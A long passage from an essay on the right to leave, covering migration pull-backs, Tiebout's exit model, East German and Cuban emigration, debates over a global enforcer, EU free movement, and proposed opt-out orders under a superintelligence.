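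The UN Human Rights Committee takes a wider view of jurisdiction. In 2021 it held Italy responsible for failing to respond promptly to a ship sinking outside Italian waters in 2013, where more than 200 people drowned. It found jurisdiction because Italy's decisions had affected the victims directly and foreseeably. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova objects to stretching jurisdiction this far, because a state could end up owing human rights duties to people all over the world. Violeta Moreno-Lax, who represented the survivors in *S.S.*, proposes a narrower test, which the European court rejected. Under her test, a state has jurisdiction if it effectively controls the system that stops people, even if another state's officers operate it. This seems to meet much of Stoyanova's concern, because paying for the patrol boats, training the crews and directing them involves far more control than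 adopting a policy that affects foreigners.

The survivors in *S.S.* did not rely on the right to leave, which McDonnell considers a missed opportunity. They had some reason for caution, because the court had said that right did not apply in *Xhavara v. Italy and Albania* (2001). In that case, an Italian warship enforcing an agreement with Albania collided with a migrant boat, and 58 people died. The court reasoned that the measures were meant to stop Albanians from entering Italy, not from leaving Albania. McDonnell answers that a naval blockade does both. In 2020 campaign groups made this kind of argument to the Human Rights Committee on behalf of two people taken back to Libya, apparently the first such complaint about a pull-back.

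### The EU pact of 2026

The EU's new Pact on Migration and Asylum began to apply in June 2026. It mainly governs what happens to people who reach Europe, and it cannot require African governments to stop boats from leaving. McDonnell argues that it still increases the pressure on other countries to prevent departures and opens the way to processing asylum claims outside Europe. An accompanying change lets member states send an asylum seeker to a "safe third country" to which that person has no connection. A separate law, still a proposal when she wrote in July 2026, would let member states deport rejected asylum seekers to "return hubs" outside the EU.

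People transferred this way would also have a right to leave the host country. Suppose Italy sends a Sudanese man to a country he has never seen, and he tries to leave it for Europe. The arrangement works for Italy only if the host stops him, but McDonnell doubts that the host could lawfully hold him there to keep him out of Europe.

### The case for stopping the boats

Nearly 30,000 people died or disappeared while crossing the Mediterranean between 2014 and 2023. Smugglers charge people to travel in boats that may not survive the journey, so governments can argue that stopping departures prevents deaths at sea. A UN treaty on smuggling also obliges its members to strengthen their border controls. Governments can also appeal to democracy, arguing that citizens' decisions about whom to admit mean little if anyone who survives the crossing can stay for years while officials examine a claim.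 The crossing also favours people with money and physical strength. A government in control of its border could instead take the most vulnerable refugees directly from camps, and voters might be more willing to accept them.

McDonnell replies that a rescue has to end in a place of safety, and that Libya is not one. An Italian court in Crotone agreed in 2024, when it refused to treat an armed Libyan intervention as a rescue. McDonnell also quotes a UN expert's warning that keeping people in a country where their lives are in danger, supposedly to save them from the journey, permits "a more secret death elsewhere".

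Recent figures also count against the claim that fewer crossings mean fewer deaths. According to ABC News' *Fewer migrants are reaching Europe by sea but more people are dying* (2026), arrivals in Italy by the central Mediterranean route fell from more than 48,000 in the first eight and a half months of 2025 to more than 21,000 in the same period of 2026, while deaths on the route rose from 844 to 996. Weather and chance affect these numbers, and more people might have died if more had sailed. But people trying to avoid patrols may also choose longer routes and worse boats.

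Macklin argues that restrictive migration laws create the smugglers' market, because people who could buy an airline ticket would not pay for a place in a dinghy, and that how a person travels has no bearing on whether she is a refugee. She accepts that states may regulate migration, but thinks they must justify each limit on the right to leave with more than a general appeal to border control. McDonnell adds that a state can control entry at its own border, but this will not persuade governments that want to prevent people from claiming asylum there.

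The argument from democracy would be stronger if governments admitted more refugees directly as they stopped more boats. The EU's 2016 deal with Turkey included such an exchange: the EU promised to resettle one Syrian from Turkey for each Syrian it sent back there from Greece. But resettlement worldwide has since fallen sharply. Even under a generous exchange, a man whom the coast guard takes back to a Libyan cell would be unable to go to any other country, not just Italy, where voters may have the right to decide who enters.

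## Does the freedom to leave restrain rulers, and whom does it protect?

Archipelago models rely on exit to help people who never leave. The argument is that if residents can go, a ruler who wants to keep them has to treat them better.

The argument is much older than the models. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, quotes a 1778 letter by the French statesman Turgot, who predicted that the refuge America offered to the oppressed would oblige European governments "to be just and enlightened". Montesquieu had already argued that once merchants could move their wealth abroad with a bill of exchange, princes could no longer seize it at will and had to govern more wisely. In the essay that Slate Star Codex Abridged reprints, Alexander makes the same prediction about work, guessing that oppressors who lose their workers to the factory down the road will eventually at least allow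 a union.

### Tiebout's model

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the idea its standard form in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Writing about American towns and suburbs, he argued that people show how much they value public services such as parks and police when they choose where to live. A family that wants good schools moves to a town with good schools and the taxes to match. Tiebout was answering economists who had argued that no market could show how much people value these services, because everyone gains by understating their wishes and letting others pay.

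He called this an extreme model and listed seven assumptions. Few of them fit the system of states:

| Tiebout's assumption | Among states |
|---|---|
| People can move freely to the community that suits them best | Both the state they leave and the state they want to enter may stop them |
| They know what every community charges and provides | Some governments censor what people learn about other countries |
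| There are many communities to choose from | There are some 200, but each admits few foreigners |
| Jobs do not limit the choice, because everyone lives on dividends | Most people live on wages |
| No community's services help or harm another | Pollution, disease and war cross borders |
| Each community has a best size, at which its services cost least per head | Nobody knows the best size of a country |
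| Communities below that size seek newcomers, and those above it discourage them | Governments often refuse newcomers whatever the country's size |

The first assumption matters most. Suppose each of an island's 1,000 residents values life there at 100, the same as life on the next island. The ruler then starts taking an amount t from each resident and gives nothing in return. By Bader's inequality, a resident leaves only if t exceeds c, her cost of moving. If c is zero, as in Tiebout's model, a tax of 1 empties the island. But suppose c is 10 for 600 residents and 20 for the other 400, who have less money or speak only the local language.

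| What the ruler takes | Who leaves | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from everyone | Nobody | 10,000 |
| 20 from everyone | The 600 | 8,000 |
| 10 from each of the 600, 20 from each of the 400 | Nobody | 14,000 |

The ruler can make everyone worse off by 10 without losing anyone. If he has to tax everyone alike, he stops there, because a tax of 20 would drive away the 600 and reduce his revenue. The 400 then benefit from having neighbours who can leave more easily. The 400 lose this protection as soon as the ruler can tax them separately.

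Governments treat mobile people differently. In a 2017 article, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder gave the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad. The political scientists concluded from a formal model that voice has power only when the speaker can leave.

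In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that this conclusion overlooks people who cannot leave, who may organise because they have no other way to improve their lives. He thinks people may be worst off when leaving is difficult but possible, since some leave and the rest find it harder to organise.

Exit can also restrain a ruler from doing something good. Hirschman observed that capital often flees countries that plan to tax the privileges of the rich or share the gains of growth more equally. The people who stay may then lose a reform that most of them wanted.

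### Ireland, East Germany and the Wall

In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 of every thousand residents a year, mostly to Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the government adopted an economic plan meant to bring in industry and keep people at home. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. This is Hirschman's best case of exit improving a government, though he was unsure how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to fewer jobs in a weaker British economy.

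East Germany had a similar problem. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, estimate that 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, about 15 per cent of the 1949 population. The young and well educated were especially likely to go. For a time the departures led to concessions. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, alarmed by the numbers, told the East German government to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to ease its pressure on small businesses. People kept leaving, and in August 1961 the government sealed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall.

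Unlike a shop that is losing customers, a state can stop its remaining people from leaving. The threat of exit therefore gives a ruler a reason to govern better but also a reason to close the border, and Tiebout's model does not predict which the ruler will prefer.

In his 1970 book, Hirschman argued that exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most about a decline, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. East Germany fitted this account for most of its history. After 1961 the government still let out about 25,000 people a year, and from 1976 it deliberately included opponents. In 1984 it let out tens of thousands. A historian quoted by Michel and colleagues says this "hit opposition groups hard", because they kept losing members. Some who stayed resented the departures, and one group of reformers wrote in a newspaper appeal that "those who leave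 diminish our hope".

Then in September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. About 344,000 people moved from East to West Germany that year, roughly 2 per cent of the population. In Leipzig, crowds demonstrated every Monday, some shouting that they wanted to leave and others that they were staying. On 6 November more than 300,000 people took part, and three days later the Wall opened.

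Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted that East Germany's collapse did not fit his earlier account, because flight and protest had reinforced each other and together brought down the regime. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point and let people who had kept their discontent to themselves see how many others shared it.

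The two accounts are compatible if the effect of emigration depends on who controls it. In 1984 the government chose who left, and they went quietly. In 1989 people left without its permission, and West German television showed them leaving. Michel and colleagues cite evidence that places with higher emigration earlier in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989, which suggests that the earlier, controlled emigration had weakened voice, as the government intended. Officials were still trying to use controlled exit on the night the Wall opened, when they told the commander of one crossing to pick out the "more aggressive" people, let them through and stamp their papers so that they could not come back.

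Exit helped bring down the East German regime, but so did the decisions of other governments. East Germans could leave because Hungary let them through and West Germany treated them as its own citizens, and Gorbachev did not send troops to save the government.

### When departures help the ruler

Cuba's government has more openly used emigration to remove opponents. In April 1980 about 10,000 people who wanted to leave crowded into the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana. Fidel Castro then opened the port of Mariel and let Cubans in the United States collect their relatives by boat. By October some 125,000 people had left. State agents decided who could board, although the boatlift looked chaotic. They let out the people from the embassy and several thousand current and former political prisoners, and added some criminals and mentally ill people whom the state did not want to support.

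Ordinary applicants could leave only if a relative came for them. Mobs beat applicants and threw eggs at them for wanting to leave. One man remembered his teacher telling the class to vandalise the homes of families who wanted to go.

Cuba dropped its exit visa for most people in 2013. In July 2021 it had its largest protests in decades. That November, Nicaragua stopped requiring visas from Cubans, which opened a land route to the United States. Cuban government figures show that the population fell by about 10 per cent over 2022 and 2023, mostly through emigration. There were no protests on the scale of 2021 in those two years. The departures may have helped the government avoid them, but so may the long prison sentences it gave hundreds of protesters.

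Michel and colleagues tested whether governments selectively let opponents leave. They drew 600 files at random from East Berlin's emigration records from the 1980s, found that 540 were applications, and compared the people the state let go with those it refused. Active opposition, such as protesting or contacting a Western embassy, raised the chance of approval on a first application by about 12 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly half. The most threatening kinds of opposition raised it by 20 points. The effect of active opposition was nearly three times as large for people applying for at least the fourth time as for first applicants.

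Opposition also raised the chance of surveillance or prison after a first application by 15.5 percentage points. The study explains this as a way of screening applicants. If the state had simply given opponents visas, anyone who wanted to leave would have pretended to oppose it, so it made applying painful enough to deter all but the most determined.

The state was also reluctant to lose useful people. Applicants over 60 had about a 60 per cent chance of approval, against about 25 per cent for younger ones, and a professional had less than half the chance of someone without a job. The archipelago argument works only if the people whose departure would most hurt a government can leave, and these were the people the state was most likely to refuse.

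The files show whom the government let leave, but not whether letting them leave kept it in power longer. The policy also had a drawback, because applications to leave quadrupled after the 1984 release.

Miller and Peters (2020), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, compared autocracies around the world using half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. Because autocrats affect how many people leave, Miller and Peters avoided confusing cause and effect by predicting each country's emigration from features its ruler could not easily change, such as geography. Countries whose emigrants were likely to go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted exit more. Where predicted economic emigration was high, autocrats tended to stay in power and to allow freer exit. An autocrat may therefore open the border because he expects it to keep him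 in power.

Departures can also change a place's politics long after the ruler has gone. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, covers the emigrants who left after the failed revolutions of 1848. Where emigration between 1848 and 1854 was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi vote share was later 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Emigration in other periods, which was mostly economic, had no such effect. Perhaps these places lost the liberals who would have passed on their politics, but the correlation spans eighty years, and much else could have affected the vote in that time.

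Evidence from Sweden gives more support to Turgot. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied the mass emigration to America that followed severe frosts in the 1860s. They compared places that the frosts had hit equally hard but that lay at different distances from an emigration port. Places that lost more people later had more union members, more strikes and higher welfare spending. Unlike the East Germans, Swedish workers did not need the government's permission to leave, and those who could credibly threaten to go to America seem to have bargained harder at home.

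### How few people leave

The UN estimates that 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. That figure includes some people who moved within a country that later broke up, such as Ukrainians who moved to Russia in Soviet times.

Not all of the other 96 per cent have chosen to stay. In Gallup's worldwide surveys, about one adult in six says they would like to move permanently to another country. Many of them are too poor to leave. Michael Clemens has found that as poor countries grow richer, emigration tends to rise until income reaches about $10,000 per person, because more people can afford to go.

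Alexander admits that even people with good exit rights seldom use them. Americans can get a passport cheaply, and Canada is next door, shares their language and has policies that many of them say they prefer. They can move to another state by driving there and renting a room. Few make either move for political reasons. He thinks property, family, friends and jobs keep people in place, so only refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich can really leave their country behind.

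Alexander sees little of the political sorting between the fifty states that Tiebout's model predicts, even though their taxes, schools and gun laws differ a good deal and no border guard stops people from moving. The fact that Americans stay in their country is easier to dismiss, because one could answer that they find their government tolerable and that a ruler needs to fear only the few who are close to leaving.

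### Who can use the right to leave

In the island example, the 400 residents with the highest moving costs were the easiest to exploit. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that women and girls are often in that position within their own communities. She pointed out that many traditional groups give girls less schooling than boys, marry them young, and teach them from childhood that their place is in the family. By the time a girl is old enough to leave, she may have children and no way to earn a living. Okin added that women who cannot credibly threaten to leave also have less say within the group.

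Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) discusses how groups make leaving harder. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Ending school then prepares the children for life on an Amish farm and for little else. In a 1970 Canadian case, a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled members who had joined another church. The colony owned everything in common, and the court held that the expelled members had no claim to a share.

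Barry thought the law should limit a group's power to make leaving ruinous, and should ensure that children get a proper education. He did not want it to remove every hardship of leaving. A church may still tell a woman who leaves that she is damned, and her old friends may stop speaking to her. Fagan, in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, places Barry at one end of the range of liberal views, because he would protect individuals equally even if that harmed their religious or cultural community.

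Baccarini and Perhat make the objection by comparing two imaginary women. The first, Fatima, comes from Kukathas. She is a wife and mother in a village who accepts her life and has never wanted another. Like the fisherman in Kelantan, she counts as free on his view. Baccarini and Perhat add Meliha, who lives under similar rules but hates her life and is outraged by how her community treats women, yet stays because she believes she has nowhere else to go.

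Telling Meliha about other communities would not be enough, because she might die on the journey and would lack the skills to live there if she arrived. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that a right to leave must include information about alternatives, a realistic chance of a decent life in at least one, and the ability to judge one's own situation. The last requirement goes beyond the six conditions of exit. They defend it with the example of Meghan, a judge who convicts a man in good conscience because an intelligence agency has hidden evidence from her. If Meghan is really acting on the agency's judgment despite her good conscience, Fatima's contentment may not settle whether Fatima is free.

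### Kukathas's reply

Kukathas answers part of this by saying that every choice involves giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's pay gives her more to lose by quitting, and does nothing wrong. But the comparison does not fit Meliha, because the employer makes the worker better off. In terms of Bader's inequality, the employer raises u(A), the value of staying. Meliha's community keeps her from leaving without making her better off. It lowers u(B), the value of every other life open to her, by keeping her from learning how to live it.

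His main reply is that central power can't be trusted, which is also why he rejected a court above his Federation of Liberty. He concedes that without such a power some groups could go on mutilating girls and oppressing women. But he argues that a cruel group harms its own members, some of whom may escape to another group. An authority strong enough to correct every group can impose its own errors on all of them, leaving people nowhere to escape to.

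Baccarini and Perhat prefer to take that risk with a constitutional state, whose laws and institutions give people some means of resisting abuse. They admit that these can fail, citing Hungary and Poland. They also consider a compromise by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who would let communities live by illiberal rules as long as they educated their children well enough to leave. They doubt that this would last, because leaders who expected educated members to leave would stop providing the education, and some outside authority would then have to force them to provide it.

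A power to make sure children can leave is much narrower than a power to decide how everyone should live. Kukathas's objection is weaker against the narrower power, but not groundless. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families and put them in institutions and white homes. Officials said they were protecting the children and preparing them for a better life outside their communities.

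## Would a single global enforcer make leaving safer?

Neither the Australian officials who took those children nor the Soviet officials who refused exit visas answered to anyone outside their own country. A body strong enough to overrule both governments might have stopped them, but it could also have made mistakes as bad as theirs everywhere at once.

### The case for an enforcer

After the Soviet Union ratified the Covenant, refuseniks had a right to leave, but only OVIR, the office that had already refused them, could give them visas. Their right depended on the goodwill of those violating it, as any right does when there is no remedy.

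Kant justified the state with a similar argument. As Mikalsen (2010) explains in *In Defense of Kant's League of States*, people who live without a common authority cannot be sure that others will respect their rights, and nobody can settle their disagreements about what those rights require. Both problems affect the right to leave. A government may open its border this year and close it next year, or disagree in good faith with a tax debtor about how long a travel ban may last.

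Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian baron who joined the French Revolution, applied this reasoning to the whole world. Kleingeld (2006) reconstructs his case in *Defending the Plurality of States*. A state ends the threat of war among its own people but not with its neighbours, so Cloots asked why there should be more than one. He thought a federation could not solve this, because if its members stay sovereign, nobody can make them obey, and if they give up sovereignty, they are no longer states. He therefore wanted one republic of all individuals, with a single elected legislature.

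An enforcer of exit could be much smaller than that. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blog essay, takes Alexander's UniGov as its model and argues that the more urgently the world needs a central body, the fewer tasks that body should have. Its real-world example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If campaigners used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, it would lose its credibility, and Iran would probably build a nuclear bomb. By the same reasoning, a body that only protected exit could leave communities to run their own churches, courts and farms.

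The IAEA is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has no army. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The agency's record suggests that governments will accept a body with a narrow mandate and no power to force them to do anything, whereas UniGov would have enough force to burn a city. The essay also criticizes the US federal government for growing far beyond the short list of powers it began with.

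### Why Kant preferred a league

In 1793 Kant wrote that constant war might drive states to unite under one constitution, but that this could lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened in states that grew too large. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposed a voluntary league that would prevent war and have no power over its members. He thought a world republic was the rational solution, but because states would refuse to join one, he accepted the league as its "negative surrogate".

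The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls this worry the tyranny argument, and it has become a standard objection to world government. Scholars disagree about what Kant had in mind. Kleingeld thinks he objected to forcing people who already govern themselves through a state into a larger one, because doing so overrides the laws they have made. The strongest state would also set the terms. Cloots, for example, wanted France to annex Belgium as a step towards the world republic. When the peoples that France had invaded did not welcome its armies, he decided that despotism had impaired their judgment.

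Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that a world state would risk despotism even if every state joined willingly. Kant thought that rulers who compete with other states need wealth, which they cannot get without allowing merchants some freedom. People with that freedom learn to criticise their government. A world state would have no competitors, and most people would take little interest in decisions made so far from their own lives.

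Fang's reading fits the 1793 passage better, because Kant compares the danger he describes in it to what happens in very large states. Fang's reading also matters more for exit. Turgot expected rulers to behave better for fear of losing people to America, and Kant expected the same from fear of losing a war, but a ruler of the whole world would have neither fear.

Kant's league would still do little for someone whose own government would not let her go. In 1797 he affirmed a right to emigrate because a state does not own its subjects, though they would have to leave their land behind. In *Perpetual Peace* he gave strangers a right to visit other countries but not to settle, and allowed a country to turn them away if doing so would not destroy them. These rules are close to present-day law, including non-refoulement, and like that law they provide no one to enforce the right to leave.

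Kleingeld's argument about force is weaker against a body that acts only when someone asks. UniGov would not have to guess what people want, as an army liberating a whole people does, because a woman who walks into its embassy has made the decision herself.

### A world with no outside

In extracts posted on Econlib (2005) from his chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, but in the Soviet Union and China the leaders who came after Stalin and Mao relaxed the system. Caplan thinks totalitarian states are vulnerable to such successors as long as freer states exist. A totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind it, and what they see there weakens their faith in the system. Under a world government there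 would be no freer states to learn from, so Caplan calls movement towards one the great political danger.

He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. In a 2008 Econlib post that repeats this estimate, he warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the excuse for creating such a government. He also writes that he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

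Caplan's extracts are about what future rulers can see, but the legal scholar Ilya Somin is more concerned with exit. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he favours open borders because they let people leave governments that harm them, and he opposes world government because the people it harmed could not leave. He concedes that a world state might abolish the border controls that now stop most migrants. But many governments restrict movement inside their own territory, and a world government might do so too.

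Somin also considers how a small risk adds up. Suppose a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the chance over a century at 37 per cent, but that is roughly the chance that it survives. The chance that it falls is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The same arithmetic shows what several independent powers are worth. If each runs that risk separately and no dictatorship ever ends, the chance that all of them have fallen after a century is 0.63 multiplied by itself once for each further power:

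| Independent powers | Chance that all are dictatorships after a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.01% |

The table makes the system of states look better than it is. Democracies tend to fall in groups, as they did in Europe between the world wars, so their risks are not independent. And a free country is a refuge only if it lets people in. Many free countries attended the Evian conference in 1938, but hardly any would take more Jews.

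*Stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. It says that the world may need strong international bodies to prevent catastrophes and that a dictator could capture one, but it does not claim to know how to weigh the two risks. Nobody has good evidence for any of these figures. Caplan's argument does not depend on a precise figure, though, because a mistake that people cannot escape is worse than one they can, even if both are equally likely.

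### Kukathas against Nozick's state

Kukathas thinks the trouble would begin well before anyone seized power. Nozick had called his framework for utopia equivalent to the minimal state, but Kukathas denied this in his 2011 essay "E Pluribus Plurum". Friedman sets out Kukathas's reasons and defends Nozick in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*

Kukathas points out that even a minimal state has to collect taxes, which could destroy communities that produce little surplus. A monastery that grows its own food and sells nothing would have to start selling something to pay the tax. A state that protects exit must also decide "how easy exit is to be". It will also have its own interests and the force to pursue them, so Kukathas concludes that the state "will never be merely a framework".

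Friedman replies that Nozick was describing an ideal. Nozick argued that people who respected one another's rights would end up with a minimal state through voluntary steps. If he was right, an anarchist has no moral ground for undoing the result, however badly real states behave. Friedman adds that he knows of no place where people live without a state and have their rights respected.

This may rescue Nozick's theory, but whether an enforcer would make leaving safer depends on how real enforcers behave, so Kukathas's doubts and Friedman's last point are both relevant. But Kukathas's own working example of order without a ruler is international society, in which the Soviet Union was able to stop the refuseniks from leaving.

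How easy exit should be is the hardest question for an enforcer with a narrow mandate. The enforcer can order a colony to let its members leave. But the colony may keep all the property of members who leave, as the Hutterites did, or teach its children nothing they could use elsewhere. If the enforcer ignores this, few members will have the means to leave, even though they are allowed to. If it steps in, it has to rule on property and schooling. In terms of Bader's inequality, it has to set a limit on c, the cost of moving, and almost everything a community does affects c.

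A founding treaty could restrict the enforcer to a few simple acts, such as freeing people who ask to leave and striking down taxes on departure. Such a mandate would be easier to keep narrow, but it would not help Meliha, who never asks to leave because she believes she has nowhere to go.

Someone would also have to control the enforcer. Kant wrote in a 1784 essay that man is an animal who needs a master, and that the master will also be an animal who needs one. If the member communities control the enforcer, the powerful ones will protect themselves, as the permanent members of the Security Council do with their vetoes, but without control the communities cannot stop it when it goes wrong. A worldwide electorate could in theory control it, but Somin expects voters to know even less about a world government's policies than about their own country's. Alexander does not explain who runs UniGov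 or how anyone could remove them.

### Leaving a community and leaving the order

A person can leave a community and still live under the order that contains it. The daughter in Alexander's example can leave Christiantopia, but wherever she goes, UniGov will tax her community and send a teacher to her children. To leave the order, she would have to get away from UniGov itself, and its ships only go to places it rules.

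In the United States, a central court has protected both leaving a state and entering one. In *Crandall v. Nevada* (1868), the Supreme Court struck down a Nevada tax of one dollar on each passenger who left the state by rail or stagecoach. In 1941 it struck down a California law against bringing poor people into the state. The Court dealt with Nevada's tax far more simply than anyone dealt with the Soviet exit tax.

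The same federal government had also helped to hunt down people who escaped from slavery. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to help return them, even from states that had abolished slavery. The accused could not testify, and the commissioner who heard the case received ten dollars for sending the person back and five for not doing so. Thousands of people who had already escaped the slave states were safe only after they left the United States for Canada, where the Act did not apply.

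Cloots's universal republic would have left people no other country, such as Canada, to flee to. The French government, which he wanted to extend to the whole world, permanently banished people who had fled it and punished their return with death. It guillotined Cloots in 1794, partly because he was a foreigner.

An enforcer would make it safer to leave a community, but if it ruled everywhere, no one could leave its rule. At present, most people who cannot leave are held by their own state or shut out by others, so a decent enforcer would help them a great deal. The objection is that people would have no way out if it stopped being decent.

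### Guarantors, great powers and courts

Some arrangements, such as treaty guarantors, offer people outside help without putting the whole world under one authority. But the guarantors of 1648 acted for their own reasons and did little for emigrants.

A few rival great powers may do better than a single enforcer, because each has a reason to welcome people who flee the others. The United States took in Soviet emigrants partly to embarrass Moscow. But rivals can cooperate against the people who flee. At Yalta in 1945, Britain and the United States agreed to hand over Soviet citizens whom their armies had liberated, and they sent many back by force.

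A court with limited membership cannot trap anyone, because there are always countries outside it. But that also means the people who need the court most can lose its protection, as Russians lost the protection of the European Court of Human Rights.

### Free movement in the European Union

The European Union comes closest to combining a right to leave, a right to enter and an enforcer. The Treaty of Rome gave workers a right to move between member states in 1957, and the Union later extended it to all citizens of those states. A 2004 directive forbids exit visas for travel between member states and requires each state to issue its citizens a passport or identity card. Other member states must let them in and allow them to stay for three months without conditions, or longer if they work or can support themselves. After five years they normally gain a permanent right to stay. A state may still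 restrict a person's movement on grounds such as public security, but only because of that person's own conduct.

Gheorghe Jipa's case shows how this helps someone whose own state wants to keep him in. In 2006 Belgium sent Jipa back to Romania for staying illegally, and the Romanian authorities asked a court to ban him from travelling to Belgium for up to three years. By then Romania was in the EU, so the judges could ask the EU's Court of Justice what the law allowed. It answered in July 2008 that Belgium's decision was not enough to justify a ban. Jipa's own conduct would have to pose a genuine and serious threat. His judges got this answer before they had decided his case, whereas Stamose, the Bulgarian student, waited nine years for a ruling from Strasbourg on a similar ban.

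The Court of Justice has no police and depends on national judges, who must set aside any national law that conflicts with EU law. A government that wants to defy the court can therefore start by putting pressure on its own judges. In October 2021, the court fined Poland a million euros a day for keeping a system for disciplining judges that it had ordered Poland to suspend. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, deducted the money from Poland's EU funds, which works only when a member receives more than it owes.

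The Union's experience also supports Kukathas on mandates. Adrian Coman, a Romanian, married an American man in Brussels, but Romania refused to let his husband live in the country as a spouse. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that Romania had to allow it, because otherwise Coman could not move freely and come home with his family. Romania still refused the permit for years. A rule that began with workers crossing borders now affected who counted as married. Alexander's daughter would probably welcome that change, and the elders of Christiantopia would take it as proof that no mandate stays narrow.

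Enforcement can be weak against a large EU member too. In August 2010 the French interior ministry told officials to clear 300 illegal camps, starting with Roma camps, and France sent many Roma back to Romania and Bulgaria. The European Commission threatened to sue, but dropped the matter in October when France promised to change its law.

The right also does less for the poor. In 2014 the court let Germany refuse benefits to Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian in Leipzig who was not looking for work. Someone without a job or savings can cross the border but may be unable to stay. People who are not EU citizens mostly have no such right, and although the EU abolished exit visas among its members, it pays Tunisia to stop people from leaving.

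About 14 million EU citizens live in another member state, roughly 3 per cent of the Union's population. That is close to the share of the world's population who are migrants, although the two figures measure different things. Most Europeans evidently have reasons to stay that no court can remove. Even where many people do leave, their leaving may not make the government behave better. The political scientist Daniel Kelemen argued in 2020 that free movement helped Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, because dissatisfied citizens could leave instead of opposing it. Hungary's government did not have to choose which opponents to let out, as East Germany's did.

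EU member states, unlike Alexander's colonies, can leave, and Britain did so in 2020 without facing military force. But the decision belonged to the state, and its citizens lost the right to settle in 27 other countries. Those who had already moved could generally stay. One of them, a British woman married to a Frenchman, had lived in France since 1984. She could not vote in the referendum on leaving because Britain then denied the vote to citizens who had lived abroad for more than fifteen years. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that she had nevertheless lost her EU citizenship, and with it her vote in French local elections.

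## What does this record imply for opting out under a superintelligence?

The British woman in France could at least have applied for French citizenship or moved to a country that had never belonged to the Union. Some writers imagine a future in which a superintelligence sets the terms for everyone on Earth, so there may be no country outside its control. Several of them rely on some form of exit to keep people free in that future. Under this arrangement, which may be called an opt-out order, people can decline the superintelligence's plan for their lives or move to a community with different rules.

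### The proposals

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a "benevolent dictator", an AI that works out what a human utopia would be like and then creates it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017) lists it among the book's twelve scenarios, and Tegmark explores it without recommending it. The AI has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors. One sector offers learning, another parties, and another a farming life without famine. Many sectors are religious. People can move between sectors whenever they like, by hypersonic transport.

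In every sector, the AI forbids people to harm one another, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds rules of its own. If two women become lovers in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, the AI lets them choose between going to jail and leaving the sector forever. The AI teaches every child that other sectors exist and that she may move to one. This resembles Alexander's archipelago, with a single machine replacing UniGov's embassies, aircraft, teachers and army.

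Everyone also wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate, punish or kill them. Tegmark writes that people are "initially" free to move, but they can lose that freedom if they break a rule and end up in the prison sector. He reasons that anyone who suffers in this world has chosen to. But he adds that some people want more say over their society and keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. In Hirschman's terms, they can exit any sector but have no voice in how the world as a whole is run.

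*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would separate people much further by giving each person their own utopia. An AI advocate would act for each person on their "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. People could pool their resources and live together. A few baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and using one person's utopia as a weapon against another. Nobody would have to join a community, so someone who disliked its rules could stay out instead of having to escape.

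The philosopher Will MacAskill describes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which humanity could still reach a near-best future, rather than a final society. He suggests it should preserve, among other things, a wide choice of futures, which counts against any order that humanity could never undo. But these options belong to humanity as a whole, and a society could keep them all open even if one of its members could not leave her village.

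In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) traces viatopia back to Nozick and applies Nozick's framework to the system of states, calling the Westphalian order a "proto- meta-utopia", an unfinished version of a world of many communities. Borders stop people from moving between societies, and states own almost all the land, so people who dislike every existing society cannot start another. Ramsahoye thinks these two failings bring the present system closer to a "meta-dystopia".

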